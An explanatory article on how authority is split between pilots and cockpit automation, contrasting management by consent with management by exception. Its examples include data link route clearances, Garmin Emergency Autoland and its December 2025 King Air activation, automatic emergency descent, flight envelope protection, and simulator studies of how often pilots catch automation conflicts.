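# Management by consent and management by exception in flight deck automation

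## What do management by consent and management by exception mean?

Management by consent and management by exception are two ways of dividing authority between an aircraft's pilots and its automation. Under management by consent, the automation may not act until the pilot has explicitly approved the action. Under management by exception, the automation may start an action on its own, and the pilot can override it. In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a NASA report on airliner cockpits, Charles Billings (1991) placed both on a scale from flying by hand to automation that needs no pilot.

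A change of route shows the difference. An airliner is in cruise, and its crew has stored the route in the flight management computer (FMC), which also holds the route's altitude and speed limits and guides the autopilot. A controller wants the aircraft to pass over a different waypoint, a fixed position that serves as a corner of the route. The controller sends the instruction as a data link clearance, a digital message that replaces the spoken one and goes into the FMC without anyone retyping it.

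Under management by consent, the pilots see the proposed route on a map display next to their current one. The autopilot turns only after one of them has read the clearance, checked the new route for storms or high ground, and pressed a key to accept it. Under management by exception, the aircraft starts turning as soon as the FMC has worked out the new route. The pilots don't have to do anything to accept it, but to reject it they must notice the turn and then cancel the new route or take over from the autopilot. Under full automation, the aircraft turns and the pilots cannot override it.

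The two approaches differ largely in what happens when the pilot does nothing, and neither default is safer in every case. If the new route leads into a storm and both pilots are busy with something else, management by consent keeps the aircraft safely on its current course, while management by exception sends it towards the storm. But if the controller sent the new route to keep two aircraft apart, the busy crew is safer under management by exception, because waiting for approval leaves the aircraft on the course that the controller wanted it to leave.

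### The equipment

The autopilot moves the aircraft's controls to hold or change its heading, altitude and speed. Pilots direct it in two main ways. For an immediate change, such as a new heading, they use the mode control panel, which is almost always at the top centre of the instrument panel. For the whole route, they type waypoints and limits into the flight management computer (FMC) through a keypad with a small screen. *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) reports that some aircraft operators recognise only three levels of automation on this basis: flying by hand, flying on the autopilot with short-term instructions from the crew, and flying on the autopilot and FMC together for hours at a time.

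Two screens show the pilots what the aircraft is doing. The navigation display is the map on which they follow the route, and the primary flight display shows attitude, altitude, airspeed and heading. Together they also show the targets the crew has set and the active mode, the setting that determines what the autopilot does with an entry. The FMC is harder to read because it holds a great deal of data but can show only a small part at once, which Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, calls the keyhole property. A pilot has to realise that a piece of information matters and then remember which FMC page it is on. This affects consent because a pilot may need to look at several pages to judge a new route before approving it.

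Data link can also load a clearance from the message into the aircraft's computers automatically, without the pilot retyping it. A clearance loaded this way can still wait for approval before the aircraft follows it, so automatic loading does not rule out management by consent.

### Billings's continuum

The distinction came out of an argument about how much to automate. According to a 1989 airline industry plan that Billings quotes, the industry thought in the 1970s and early 1980s that it was right to automate as much as possible. The plan described the lack of a scientifically based philosophy for dividing tasks between the machine and the pilot as a problem. Billings responded with a "continuum" of control and management, whose steps differ in how directly the pilot is involved.

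| Step | What the automation does | What the pilot does |
|---|---|---|
| Direct manual control | Gives warnings and alerts | Flies by hand and runs the aircraft's systems |
| Assisted manual control | Amplifies control movements, steadies the aircraft, displays steering guidance | Flies by hand with these aids |
| Shared control | Reshapes the pilot's control movements and keeps the aircraft within set limits | Steers through the computers |
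| Management by delegation | Carries out directions such as a heading, an altitude or a speed | Chooses each direction and gives it to the autopilot |
| Management by consent | Works towards given goals, but needs approval before each new phase of flight or certain critical procedures | Gives or withholds approval |
| Management by exception | Performs every action that the flight requires | Watches, and steps in to stop or change an action |
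| Autonomous operation | Follows instructions that its designers built in | Has nothing to attend to or manage |

Delegation and consent are easy to confuse because the pilot approves an action in both. Under delegation, the pilot initiates the action, for example by picking a heading for the autopilot to fly. Under consent, the automation prepares the next step and the pilot decides whether to allow it.

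Billings did not think that any aircraft of the time could operate entirely at either end of the scale. Pilots also work at several levels at once, for example by setting engine thrust by hand while the autopilot follows the route. *Situation Awareness and Levels of Automation*, the abstract of a research project on the McDonnell Douglas MD-11 airliner, describes sorting each mode of that aircraft's automatic flight system into a level. It makes more sense to ask which level of management applies to a particular function than to a whole aircraft.

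Autonomous operation, the top level of Billings's scale, differs slightly from full automation as defined above. Billings calls operation autonomous when the automation demands no attention from the pilot. This includes flight controls with hard limits, which a pilot can exceed only by switching off some of the computers, and flight controls whose limits give way when the pilot pushes harder. Only controls with hard limits come close to full automation. Billings thought the difference between the two kinds was fundamental, because hard limits give ultimate command to the aircraft's designers rather than its pilots.

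Billings remarks that, taken to its logical end, the consent principle covers even a yaw damper (a device that continuously steadies the aircraft's nose from side to side), because the pilots can disable it. Under the definitions used here, however, this is management by exception, because the damper acts without approval and the pilots can switch it off. The remark does show, though, that the classification can depend on how large an action the pilot approves. A crew that enters a route before take-off and activates it has consented to the whole route, and the FMC then turns the aircraft at each waypoint without further approval. The crew therefore manages the route as a whole by consent but each turn by exception.

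### Why the pilot's part matters

Billings bases his argument on the legal rule that the pilot in command bears ultimate responsibility for the safety of the flight. United States regulations give that pilot almost unlimited authority to fulfil this responsibility. To command, the pilot must be involved, either by flying the aircraft or by managing the people and machines that fly it. To be involved, the pilot needs information about how the flight is progressing. The pilot must also be able to monitor the automation, because it can fail, and monitoring works only if the automation is predictable enough for the pilot to recognise abnormal behaviour. Billings adds that the automation should monitor the pilot too, since people also fail, and that each should have knowledge of the other's intent.

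Management by consent fits these principles well in theory. It gives the pilot something to do, shows the automation's next step before it happens, and offers a natural moment to object. Management by exception relies more on the pilot's vigilance. Billings writes that a capable and alert pilot will follow the flight even with little to do, but that good pilots also get tired, lose concentration or worry about troubles at home.

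But Billings cautioned that consent had to be "informed consent", and that more research was needed on how to keep it from becoming perfunctory. An approval keeps a pilot involved only if the pilot can see that it matters to the flight. Billings expected pilots to resent approvals invented merely to check that someone was still in the cockpit, and to find ways around them.

*Human Factors Design Guide Update* (Ahlstrom, Longo and Truitt, 2001) brought these ideas into official guidance for the United States Federal Aviation Administration, in guidelines that draw heavily on Billings. The guidelines use "shall" for rules that come from or resemble authoritative standards, and "should" for good practice that may involve trade-offs. They say that automation "shall" not remove the user from command and that users "shall" have an active role through meaningful tasks, but only that automation "should"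 allow manual override. The guidelines therefore require a system to keep its user in command even if it departs from the advice on override, and they leave designers to work out how.

### Levels and stages of automation

Engineers outside the cockpit had ranked the same relationships on a longer scale, named after Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a study of air traffic control, includes a version credited to Sheridan (1987). At level 1 the human does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer only advises, offering a complete set of options at level 2, a few at level 3 and one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. At level 7 it acts and then always informs the human, at level 8 it informs the human only on request,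 and at level 9 only if its own program calls for it. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human.

Level 5 is management by consent, and level 6 is one form of management by exception. At level 6 the human can veto an action before it starts, but in the route change above the pilot overrides a turn that has already begun. The scale has no level for an action that starts at once and that the human can still stop. Level 7 does not fit, because on the National Research Council's reading the human at that level learns of the decision but cannot influence it, which makes it a form of full automation. The gap matters because a pilot has a fixed amount of time to veto an action beforehand, while the time to stop one under way depends on the situation.

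A shorter scale from 1995, by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris, comes closer to the aviation terms. It has five levels, which Gawron lists as no automation, decision support, "consensual AI", "monitored AI" and full automation. At the consensual level, the system decides and acts once the human concurs. At the monitored level, it decides and acts, and the human can only veto. The National Research Council cites an earlier author, McDaniel, who used "monitored automation" in nearly the opposite sense, for operations that a person can watch but cannot change or override.

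All these scales reduce several things to one number. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed in 2000 that automation can take over four different functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. The ten levels mainly describe the third function, and the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) calls them levels of decision and action selection. In the route change, the data link acquires the clearance, the FMC works out what it means for the flight, the pilot or the automation decides whether to follow it, and the autopilot makes the turn. Management by consent and management by exception describe only the step between deciding and acting.

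So two pilots who both manage by consent can be in very different positions. One has personally looked up the weather and fuel figures and compares them with the proposal. The other sees a finished proposal and the information the automation selected to support it. The second pilot has the same right to refuse the proposal but far less basis for judging it.

The two-way distinction also doesn't cover how visible the automation's behaviour is. The National Research Council, following the researchers Nadine Sarter and David Woods, separates three properties. Autonomy is the capacity to carry out many operations after only an initial instruction, in response to inputs that do not come from the operator. Authority is the power to do things that the operator cannot override. Observability is how well the operator can see what the automation is doing. Consent and exception are about who has authority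 over an action. An automatic turn that a pilot may override is management by exception whether it is obvious or almost invisible. Visibility still matters for safety. In a later NASA report, *Human-Centered Aviation Automation*, Billings (1996) linked many incidents and a few serious accidents to automation that was complex, autonomous, tightly coupled and opaque, or that gave its operators too little feedback.

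Some researchers would go further and drop the scales from design work. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that the existing data on human performance can support design decisions in complex workplaces, and they question the predictive value of the whole framework. Their objection is to using levels to guide design, so the levels are still useful as labels for telling two experiments apart. But "level 5" alone is not enough to infer how many errors a pilot will catch.

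### Supervisory control

Approving and overriding are only part of the pilot's job. In a modern airliner, the pilot rarely moves the controls directly except during take-off and, usually, landing. Under this arrangement, called supervisory control, the pilot gives goals to one layer of computers, which includes the FMC and the mode control panel. That layer passes instructions to a second layer that drives the controls. Sheridan divides the human's part in supervisory control into five roles, which Olson applies to the cockpit.

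The first role is planning. When a clearance arrives, the crew decides which autopilot mode and entries will carry it out. Pilots can err by overlooking the weather or the fuel state, or by misjudging how the automation will respond. In January 1992, the crew of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg tried to program a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. In the active mode, the same entry commanded a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, and the aircraft crashed several miles short of the runway.

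The next step is teaching, or giving the automation its instructions. The typical error is entering a wrong altitude or waypoint. Such slips are generally easier to catch than a bad plan, unless the entry takes effect much later. A crew may enter a waypoint before leaving the gate and not see the consequence until many hours into the flight.

The pilot then monitors the result and intervenes if necessary. Olson reports that people are relatively poor monitors, and that pilots of highly automated aircraft tend to check particular indications to confirm that the system is doing what they expect. This makes them less likely to notice unexpected actions. Intervening is difficult because the pilot has to diagnose the problem and know a remedy that works. Taking over by hand does not always work, since some landings in very poor visibility demand more precision than a human can supply. The pilot's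 last role is to learn from how the automation behaved, and a wrong lesson distorts the next plan.

Management by consent and management by exception rely on different pilot roles. Under consent, the pilot can catch a bad plan or a wrong entry before it takes effect, but must still monitor afterward because an approved action can go wrong in its execution. Under exception, the pilot relies almost entirely on monitoring and intervening, and the automation continues if the pilot fails to act. This is a concern given the general trend Olson describes, in which pilots made fewer wrong control actions as automation took over direct control, but more often failed to act when action was necessary.

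When a clearance loads automatically, the pilot no longer teaches the automation and has much less planning to do. The remaining task is to check a plan that came from elsewhere, which is a different skill from making one.

### Workload and situation awareness

Researchers who compare the modes refer to workload and situation awareness. Workload is the demand that tasks place on a pilot's limited time and attention. Situation awareness is the pilot's knowledge of the aircraft's current state and surroundings, and of what will happen next.

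Reducing pilots' workload can create other problems. Earl Wiener, whose 1987 analysis Gawron summarises, associated fully manual work with high workload and fatigue, and fully automatic work with boredom, complacency and loss of skill. Billings observes that flight management systems relieve pilots of routine navigation but require them to program and monitor the system. Changing a route in the computer can take so much typing that pilots switch to a simpler mode, sometimes losing protections that the full system provides.

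Situation awareness can suffer when pilots have too much information or too little to do. A pilot with too much information may fixate on one part of it and miss the rest, and a pilot with too little to do may lose track of the flight. Ahlstrom and colleagues state in their guidelines that nobody can sustain awareness of a system's state passively. These risks underlie the usual arguments for consent, that approving actions helps the pilot stay aware, and for exception, that a pilot who doesn't have to approve actions has more attention for the flight. Both arguments are predictions about human behaviour that can't be settled by defining the terms.

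The interaction between the two is clearest in an emergency. On 4 November 2010, an engine of Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380, broke apart shortly after take-off from Singapore, and the debris damaged many of the aircraft's systems. Mosier, Fischer and colleagues (2017) recount in *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* that the crew spent more than 90 minutes responding to alerts on the aircraft's monitoring display. The display often directed them to repeat actions they had already completed, while a fuel leak put the aircraft increasingly out of balance. Eventually the pilots set the list of failures aside and asked what still worked. Only then could they plan the landing, which they carried out successfully.

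## Which aircraft systems wait for approval, and which act on their own?

The display on Flight 32 listed actions, and the pilots carried them out. Many aircraft systems can carry out actions themselves. Some prepare an action and wait for a keystroke, while others start when a sensor reading crosses a limit or when the pilots have done nothing for too long. An airliner has both kinds, and how much control the crew has over each system depends on its design.

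### Approving a data link clearance

When a new route arrives by data link, the crew gives two approvals, one to the controller and one to the aircraft. On a typical Boeing airliner that can load clearances automatically, the steps are as follows.

1. A chime sounds and the clearance appears on a screen. Each pilot reads it separately before they discuss it, so that one pilot's misreading doesn't pass to the other.
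2. A pilot presses LOAD. The FMC stores the new route as a pending change, and the autopilot continues along the old one.
3. The navigation display shows the pending route as a dashed white line next to the solid magenta line of the active route. The crew compares its waypoints with the message, looks for gaps, and checks the weather, high ground and fuel.
4. The crew answers the controller. "Wilco" (will comply) accepts the clearance, "unable" refuses it and "standby" asks for time.
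5. A pilot presses EXEC, short for "execute". The pending route becomes the active one, and the autopilot follows it if the pilots have selected the mode that steers by the FMC. Before this step, pressing ERASE removes the pending route.

This is management by consent because nothing the crew does before pressing EXEC changes the aircraft's path. Pressing LOAD only prepares the proposal. Airbus airliners use different words for a similar arrangement, in which the new route remains a temporary flight plan until a pilot selects INSERT.

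Because the two approvals use different keys, a crew can give one and forget the other. If the pilots send "wilco" but don't press EXEC, the controller expects a turn that the aircraft doesn't make. If they press EXEC but don't reply, the aircraft turns before the controller knows they have accepted.

After pressing EXEC, the crew can stop an unwanted turn most quickly by selecting a heading on the mode control panel, which takes the steering away from the FMC. Restoring the old route takes longer, because the pilots must enter it again or retrieve a saved copy. Climbs and descents usually need a further approval. Loading a route generally leaves the altitude on the mode control panel unchanged, and in its normal climb and descent modes the autopilot levels off at that altitude until a pilot sets a new one.

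### Emergency autoland

Garmin, an avionics manufacturer, makes an emergency autoland system that can land a small aircraft when its pilot can't. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, a 1999 crash inspired the system. A Learjet lost cabin pressure, and its pilots didn't answer controllers for nearly four hours. The plane crashed in South Dakota, and all six people on board died.

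Anyone on board can start Garmin's Emergency Autoland with a button. According to the British Civil Aviation Authority's safety notice *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), it also starts automatically if the cabin loses pressure, flight becomes unstable or the pilot takes no action for a long period. The pilot gets a chance to respond before it starts automatically.

King Air Magazine (2023) gives the timings for autoland on the Beechcraft King Air, a twin-engine turboprop. If the pilot touches no Garmin control for 20 minutes, a message appears. A minute later it turns amber and a chime sounds. After 30 more seconds it turns red, the chime sounds again and the autoland sequence begins. If cabin pressure is lost, the autopilot begins an emergency descent, turning the aircraft 90 degrees to the left and taking it down to 15,000 feet. If the crew does nothing for a minute after the aircraft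 levels off, autoland follows.

Unstable flight leads to autoland more gradually. A protection function first nudges the controls to keep the aircraft within safe limits of speed and bank. AOPA's *Hands off*, an article from the American pilots' association, explains that if the pilot resists these nudges for some time, as a disoriented pilot in cloud might, the autopilot levels the aircraft. If the pilot leaves the leveling mode on, autoland takes over. The pilot can stop this sequence at any stage, and it continues only if the pilot keeps resisting or does not respond.

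A delay before autonomous flight begins allows time to cancel an accidental start. The Civil Aviation Authority says the delay lasts up to ten seconds after a button press and two minutes after an automatic trigger. King Air Magazine gives one minute rather than two, so a pilot can't assume the delay is the same in every aircraft.

Once active, autoland sets the aircraft's transponder to the emergency code and broadcasts a mayday call. It then normally flies straight and level for 25 seconds. The US Federal Aviation Administration notice *Emergency Autoland Overview* explains that this gives controllers time to move other traffic out of the way. The system then announces its destination by radio, flies there, lands, brakes to a stop and, on some aircraft, shuts down the engines.

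A pilot can cancel autoland at any time with one press of either the red autopilot disconnect button on the control yoke or the autopilot key on the panel. The display then shows how to restart autoland, in case a passenger switched it off by mistake.

An automatic start is therefore management by exception, and the pilot has ample time to override it. If the pilot presses the button, the arrangement is closer to what Billings calls delegation, because the pilot has chosen to hand over the flight. If a passenger presses it, the arrangement is still management by exception from the pilot's side, since someone else started the action and the pilot can stop it.

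A pilot who lets autoland continue also has to know its limits. It doesn't detect other aircraft, follow instructions from controllers or a collision avoidance system, or break off a landing if the runway is blocked. Whether it checks for closed runways depends on the software version. The FAA warns in its overview, which covers the first aircraft certified in 2020, that autoland does not check closure notices, while the Civil Aviation Authority reports that recent versions do but that not every aircraft has them.

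### What happened when autoland landed an aircraft in an emergency

On 20 December 2025, a King Air B200 took off from Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. As it climbed through 23,000 feet, the cabin rapidly lost pressure and the pilots put on their oxygen masks. The emergency descent and autoland both started automatically. The pilots were conscious but left autoland on, and it landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver.

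The pilots could have cancelled it, but their company, Buffalo River Aviation, told FlightGlobal that they "consciously elected" not to and were ready to take over if the system malfunctioned. It gave several reasons: they were flying in cloud and ice over mountains, they did not know why the pressure had failed, and the system was "all-or-nothing". The pilots had not spoken publicly when The Air Current reported on the flight, so this account of their reasoning comes from their employer, which had praised their judgement.

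The crew could cancel autoland only as a whole, so they could not leave the system flying and reject just its restriction on the radio. A pilot flying nearby recorded one of them saying that they could talk only on the emergency frequency, and someone else on the radio said that they could not switch unless they cancelled autoland. To get normal use of the radio back, the pilots would have had to take over the flying as well, at least for a moment.

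Meanwhile, autoland was announcing "pilot incapacitation" on the radio, and early news reports mistakenly took this literally. The system infers incapacity from a lack of response, so it cannot distinguish pilots who choose to do nothing from pilots who have passed out. According to the sequence described in King Air Magazine, this crew could have intervened at any time during the descent to 15,000 feet or in the minute after it. The operator's account covers only their decision to leave autoland on once it had started.

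It is hard to tell whether the crew made the safer choice, despite the good outcome. Phil Straub of Garmin told The Air Current that a flight that loses its crew has little chance of ending well. For that reason, regulators certified autoland to a lower reliability standard than airliners' automatic landing systems. A system can be much safer than an unconscious crew without being safer than two conscious pilots, even in bad weather. The flight manual therefore limits autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation. Buffalo River defended the crew's choice by citing the pilots' emergency authority, which AIN's *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (2025) identifies as the federal rule FAR 91.3.

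Nearly ten months later, this was still the only recorded activation outside testing, according to *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026). One successful landing shows that the system can work in a real emergency, but it is too little evidence to estimate how often it would. Autoland also has not yet had to save a crew that could not act, which is the situation Garmin built it for.

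### Automatic emergency descent

The descent that came before autoland on the King Air also exists as a separate system on larger aircraft. When a cabin loses pressure at high altitude, lack of oxygen may soon impair the people inside, and the remedy is nearly always to descend. Manufacturers differ on how long the system should wait for the crew to act before it starts the descent.

Airbus' *Safety Innovation #9* (2023) describes how A350 pilots can start the descent after a loss of cabin pressure by pressing a button and extending the speed brakes. The aircraft then descends automatically and avoids high ground. If the pilots don't react to the pressure loss, the descent begins after a countdown, which Aviation Today (2018) gives as 15 seconds. The manoeuvre is therefore delegation when a pilot starts it and management by exception when the countdown does. In an early FlightGlobal description,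 from before Airbus had committed to the system, the crew could stop the countdown by cancelling the warning or taking control.

Dassault had earlier introduced a similar function on its Falcon business jets. Honeywell's product page *Automatic Descent Mode ADM Your Ticket to Operational Safety* lists three triggers for it, which are an engaged autopilot, an altitude above 30,000 feet and a cabin altitude of at least 9,700 feet. Cabin altitude is the height at which the outside air would be as thin as the air in the cabin. When all three conditions are met, the aircraft turns 90 degrees to the left, reduces thrust to idle and descends to 15,000 feet. Honeywell mentions no countdown. The function stays active until a pilot disengages the autopilot, so the crew can object mainly after the descent has begun.

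The Airbus countdown gives a healthy crew 15 seconds to refuse a needless descent, but it also delays a necessary descent by 15 seconds when the crew is already impaired. The short wait reflects an assumption that a crew that doesn't respond is probably in trouble.

### Automatic reconfiguration of aircraft systems

Fuel, hydraulic and electrical systems often reconfigure automatically after a failure, without waiting for the pilots' approval or giving them a countdown in which to veto the change. If an engine-driven generator fails on a modern airliner, switches close automatically and another generator takes over its load. The pilots usually learn of the failure and the change at about the same time, from the alerting display.

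Billings singles out the McDonnell Douglas MD-11, then new, because it reconfigured its systems after certain hardware failures, leaving the crew even less of that work. In some phases of flight, it also tried to infer the pilots' intentions and adjusted aircraft and engine settings to match the recommended procedures. Unlike a generator switchover, this second function depends on a guess about the pilots' plan.

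The power transfer unit on the Airbus A320 acts on its own, but pilots still need a switch to turn it off. It starts when the pressure in one of two hydraulic systems falls well below the other's, and it uses the healthy system to drive the weak one. This helps if a pump has failed. But the unit also starts if the weak system has lost its fluid, in which case it can overheat, and the checklist directs the crew to turn it off.

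Most of these changes are reversible as long as the equipment still works. Pilots generally perform the irreversible steps themselves. When an engine catches fire in flight on an airliner, for example, a pilot shuts it down and discharges the extinguisher by hand.

### Flight envelope protection

A flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which an aircraft can fly safely. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. The computers can therefore limit the effect of the pilot's inputs.

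Airbus uses hard limits, while Boeing uses soft limits that the pilot can override. With its normal protections working, an A320 will not bank beyond 67 degrees, however far the pilot pushes the sidestick. On the 777, the control wheel starts to resist when the bank passes about 35 degrees, but a pilot who pushes harder can go further. Pilots of both aircraft fly freely within the limits, so even the Airbus design comes close to full automation only at the limits.

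The argument for hard limits is that they help pilots respond to sudden danger. A pilot who sees a mountain ahead can pull the sidestick fully back and get the steepest safe climb without judging how close the aircraft is to a stall, the point at which the wings lose lift. The objection is that designers can't foresee every emergency. Rudisill points out in *Crew/Automation Interaction in Space Transportation Systems* that envelope protection keeps a crew from manoeuvring outside the limits even in an emergency.

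*The Design Principles of Flight Deck Automation* (Brennan and Li, 2017) reviews both philosophies. It describes one study in which pilots' comments tended to favour the aircraft they flew, and another in which only Airbus pilots favoured hard limits, so pilots' opinions don't settle which philosophy is better. Brennan and Li also analysed incident reports that crews had filed with NASA, 89 usable ones for each manufacturer. An automation problem came first in 61 of the Airbus reports and 45 of the Boeing reports, but they found no sign that the design philosophies themselves had harmed crews' performance. Their analysis could hardly have detected such harm, because they picked equal numbers of reports from each manufacturer, so the counts are not accident rates, and an "automation problem" covers far more than envelope protection.

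An aircraft can also lose its hard limits during a flight. In 2009, Air France Flight 447 received false airspeed readings over the Atlantic. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls changed to a mode without the normal stall protection. One pilot's inputs then put the aircraft into a stall, and it never recovered. Airbus pilots have to know whether a limit still applies, and this can change when they are busiest.

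Soft limits depend more on the pilot knowing how to override them, and force on the controls does not always work. In 1994, the crew of a China Airlines Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya accidentally activated go-around, the autopilot mode for abandoning a landing and climbing away. They pushed the control column forward to continue down, while the autopilot trimmed the tail to raise the nose. In other conditions, such a push would have disconnected the autopilot. According to Rudisill, the designers had removed that effect in this mode below a certain altitude, as a protection, and the crew may have believed that they were flying by hand. The aircraft pitched up, stalled and crashed, although the pilots could have disconnected the autopilot another way. Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX later faced a related problem with an automatic function that early manuals did not describe.

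### Comparing the systems

Four questions separate these systems more finely than the names of the two modes do.

| System | Who starts the action? | Does the pilot get a warning first? | How long can the pilot override it? | Can the pilot undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route clearance by data link | A pilot, by pressing EXEC | Yes, the pending route appears on the map | As long as the aircraft follows the route | Yes, by restoring the old route |
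| Emergency autoland, button | A pilot or passenger | Up to ten seconds, depending on the aircraft | Throughout the flight and landing | In the air, but not once the aircraft is down |
| Emergency autoland, automatic | The automation, when the pilot doesn't respond | Yes, one or two minutes | Throughout the flight and landing | In the air, but not once the aircraft is down |
| Emergency descent, Airbus A350 | A pilot, or the automation after a countdown | Yes, 15 seconds before an automatic start | Throughout the descent | Yes, but climbing again may be unsafe without cabin pressure |
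| Emergency descent, Dassault Falcon | The automation | No countdown | Until the descent ends, by disengaging the autopilot | Yes, with the same danger |
| Electrical or hydraulic switching | The automation | Usually not | As long as a manual switch works | Usually |
| Airbus hard limits | The flight control computers | Some limits appear on the displays | Not at all while normal protections work | The limit stops acting when the pilot eases off |
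| Boeing soft limits | The flight control computers | Rising force on the controls | As long as the pilot can push harder | The force fades when the pilot eases off |

The override window is the time in which a pilot can still prevent harm by stepping in. It can close long before the disconnect button stops working, because cancelling stops the automation but doesn't undo what it has already done. For example, a pilot can disconnect autoland seconds before touchdown, but by then the aircraft may be short of height and lined up with a runway that the pilot didn't choose.

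### Several modes in one flight

A single A350 flight can include nearly all of these arrangements. The crew activates a route before take-off and may approve a new one by data link over the ocean. The hard limits apply whenever the normal protections are working. If a generator fails, the electrical system switches over automatically and the crew sees a message afterwards. If the cabin loses pressure, the pilots can press the descent button, but the aircraft descends automatically if they don't. Pilots have to remember which systems wait for their approval, often while several are active.

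One approval can also release several later actions, as it does when a crew activates a whole route. Arming the approach mode before landing does the same on a smaller scale. The pilot presses a button, and minutes later, when the aircraft reaches the radio beam that leads to the runway, the autopilot turns to follow it and then starts down without further approval. Conditions may have changed since the pilot armed the mode.

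Autoland goes furthest in this direction. On the King Air, after one press of a button, the system chooses an airport, inflates the de-icing boots on a three-minute timer, extends the flaps and landing gear as the aircraft slows, brakes, and stops the engines below five knots. Billings wanted consent to be informed, and a pilot would need to know a good deal about Autoland to give informed consent. Yet the King Air's flight manual supplement describes the system only in general terms and, according to The Air Current, does not mention that it cannot go around.

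## How often do pilots notice a wrong action before they approve it?

A route clearance gives pilots a better basis for informed consent than Autoland does, because they can inspect the pending route before pressing EXEC. Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter used a flight simulator to test how well pilots use that opportunity. They report in *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (2001) that pilots often failed to notice a problem with what the automation was about to do, and so let it go ahead.

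Thirty Boeing 757 pilots were each asked to fly eight descents while responding to a series of clearances from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict. In some, the clearance required something the crew should have refused. In others, the clearance was sound, but the automation was going to carry it out in a way the pilot would not want. The paper's abstract describes the results in words and gives no detection rates, so it doesn't show what percentage of the conflicts pilots noticed.

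### Goal conflicts and implementation conflicts

The researchers' earlier survey of pilots suggested that pilots and automation come into conflict at two levels. Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, call the first a goal conflict, in which the goal is inappropriate or impossible. It is inappropriate if the clearance conflicts with regulations or other constraints on the flight, and impossible if the clearance conflicts with the aircraft's current state. The second is an implementation conflict, in which the automation does less than the pilot expects, more, or something different.

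| Conflict | Example |
|---|---|
| Inappropriate goal | A clearance tells the crew to fly at 280 knots below 10,000 feet, where US rules normally allow no more than 250 |
| Impossible goal | A clearance tells the crew to descend to 12,000 feet when the aircraft is already at 11,000 |
| Automation does less | The FMC takes in a new route with a lower altitude, but the aircraft stays level because nobody has changed the altitude on the mode control panel |
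| Automation does more | A pilot changes the landing runway, and the FMC also deletes the altitude limits for the descent |
| Automation does something different | The crew expects a late, steep descent, but the FMC starts down early and descends gently |

The impossible descent and the deleted limits come from Olson and Sarter's own work. The other examples only illustrate their definitions.

Pilots were particularly bad at detecting implementation conflicts, and they were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected. Time pressure made detection worse. The researchers also compared graphic with text displays and varied whether clearances loaded automatically, but the 2001 abstract doesn't report which display format worked better.

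Under management by consent, a pilot who reads a clearance carefully and knows the state of the flight can find a goal conflict before approving the clearance. Careful reading doesn't reveal an implementation conflict, because nothing is wrong with the message. To find one before approving, the pilot has to predict what the automation will do with the message or see it on a display.

### A runway change that deletes altitude limits

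Olson describes an implementation conflict that can arise on an ordinary arrival at an airport with parallel runways. Suppose a controller tells a 757 crew to cross a waypoint at 10,000 feet, and the crew stores this limit in the FMC. A few minutes later, the controller reassigns the aircraft from the left runway to the right one.

1. A pilot selects the new runway in the FMC, which prepares a changed route.
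2. As part of the same change, the FMC deletes the altitude limits stored for the descent.
3. The pilot checks the map. The end of the route has shifted slightly to one side, as expected, and the rest looks the same as before.
4. The pilot presses EXEC.
5. The FMC no longer aims for 10,000 feet at the waypoint, and the aircraft crosses it at, say, 12,000. The controller still expects 10,000 and may have put another aircraft above.

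The designers made the FMC delete the old limits after a runway change because the change often means landing in the opposite direction, where those limits would make no sense. The FMC has no way to determine whether the controller also wants a new descent, so the designers had to choose one assumption for every runway change. Their assumption is wrong for a sidestep to a parallel runway. Pilots don't expect the deletion, so they often don't check for it and don't find it.

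The pilot in this example was not obviously careless. The automation waited for approval, and the pilot looked at the proposal, which matched the controller's instruction. But the pilot meant to approve only a new runway, and approved a new descent with the same keystroke. Requiring a second keystroke would help little if the pilot only looked at the same map again.

### Why the pilots missed the conflicts

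A pilot can discover a conflict by working out what the automation should do and checking whether it is doing that, or by noticing something unexpected because a display draws attention to it. Olson (1999) argues in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, the doctoral thesis on this research, that both methods failed because pilots had difficulty predicting the automation's behaviour and the automation gave poor feedback about its goals and actions.

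This explains why extra actions are the hardest to catch. A pilot who checks only for expected actions will notice if one is missing, but not if the automation also does something else. The pilot would then notice the extra action only if the display made it conspicuous, and a missing number on an FMC page is easy to overlook.

Pilots can miss an error even when they open the right page. In one simulator study that Olson cites from his thesis, nearly 25 percent of the pilots who opened an FMC page with the information they needed still missed the error. He blames the layout, which was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. The figure covers one error on one page and excludes pilots who never opened the page, so it is not a general miss rate.

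Time pressure makes both kinds of detection harder. Olson cites a review of research on hurried decisions, which found that people use less information or use it more superficially, give more weight to the sources they consider important, and stick to one strategy. A hurried pilot who checks the map and skips the FMC pages fits this pattern. The map is usually the more important source, but in the runway example the deletion is on a page the pilot skipped.

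Pilots with between 600 and 1,500 hours on their current aircraft type were the least likely to notice inappropriate behaviour by the data link automation. Olson suggests that they may have forgotten some of their initial training without yet having seen enough of the system's behaviour to make up for it. That is plausible, but the experiment had only 30 pilots, so each experience group must have been small.

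The thesis also links poor detection to high trust in air traffic control and to low trust in automation. The first link makes sense, since a pilot who assumes that controllers send sensible clearances has little reason to look for a bad one. The second is more surprising, because one would expect a suspicious pilot to check more. Perhaps pilots who distrust the automation use it less and know its habits less well, but this is a guess. Whatever the reason, telling pilots to trust the automation less would not be an obvious remedy.

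### When the computer suggests a plan first

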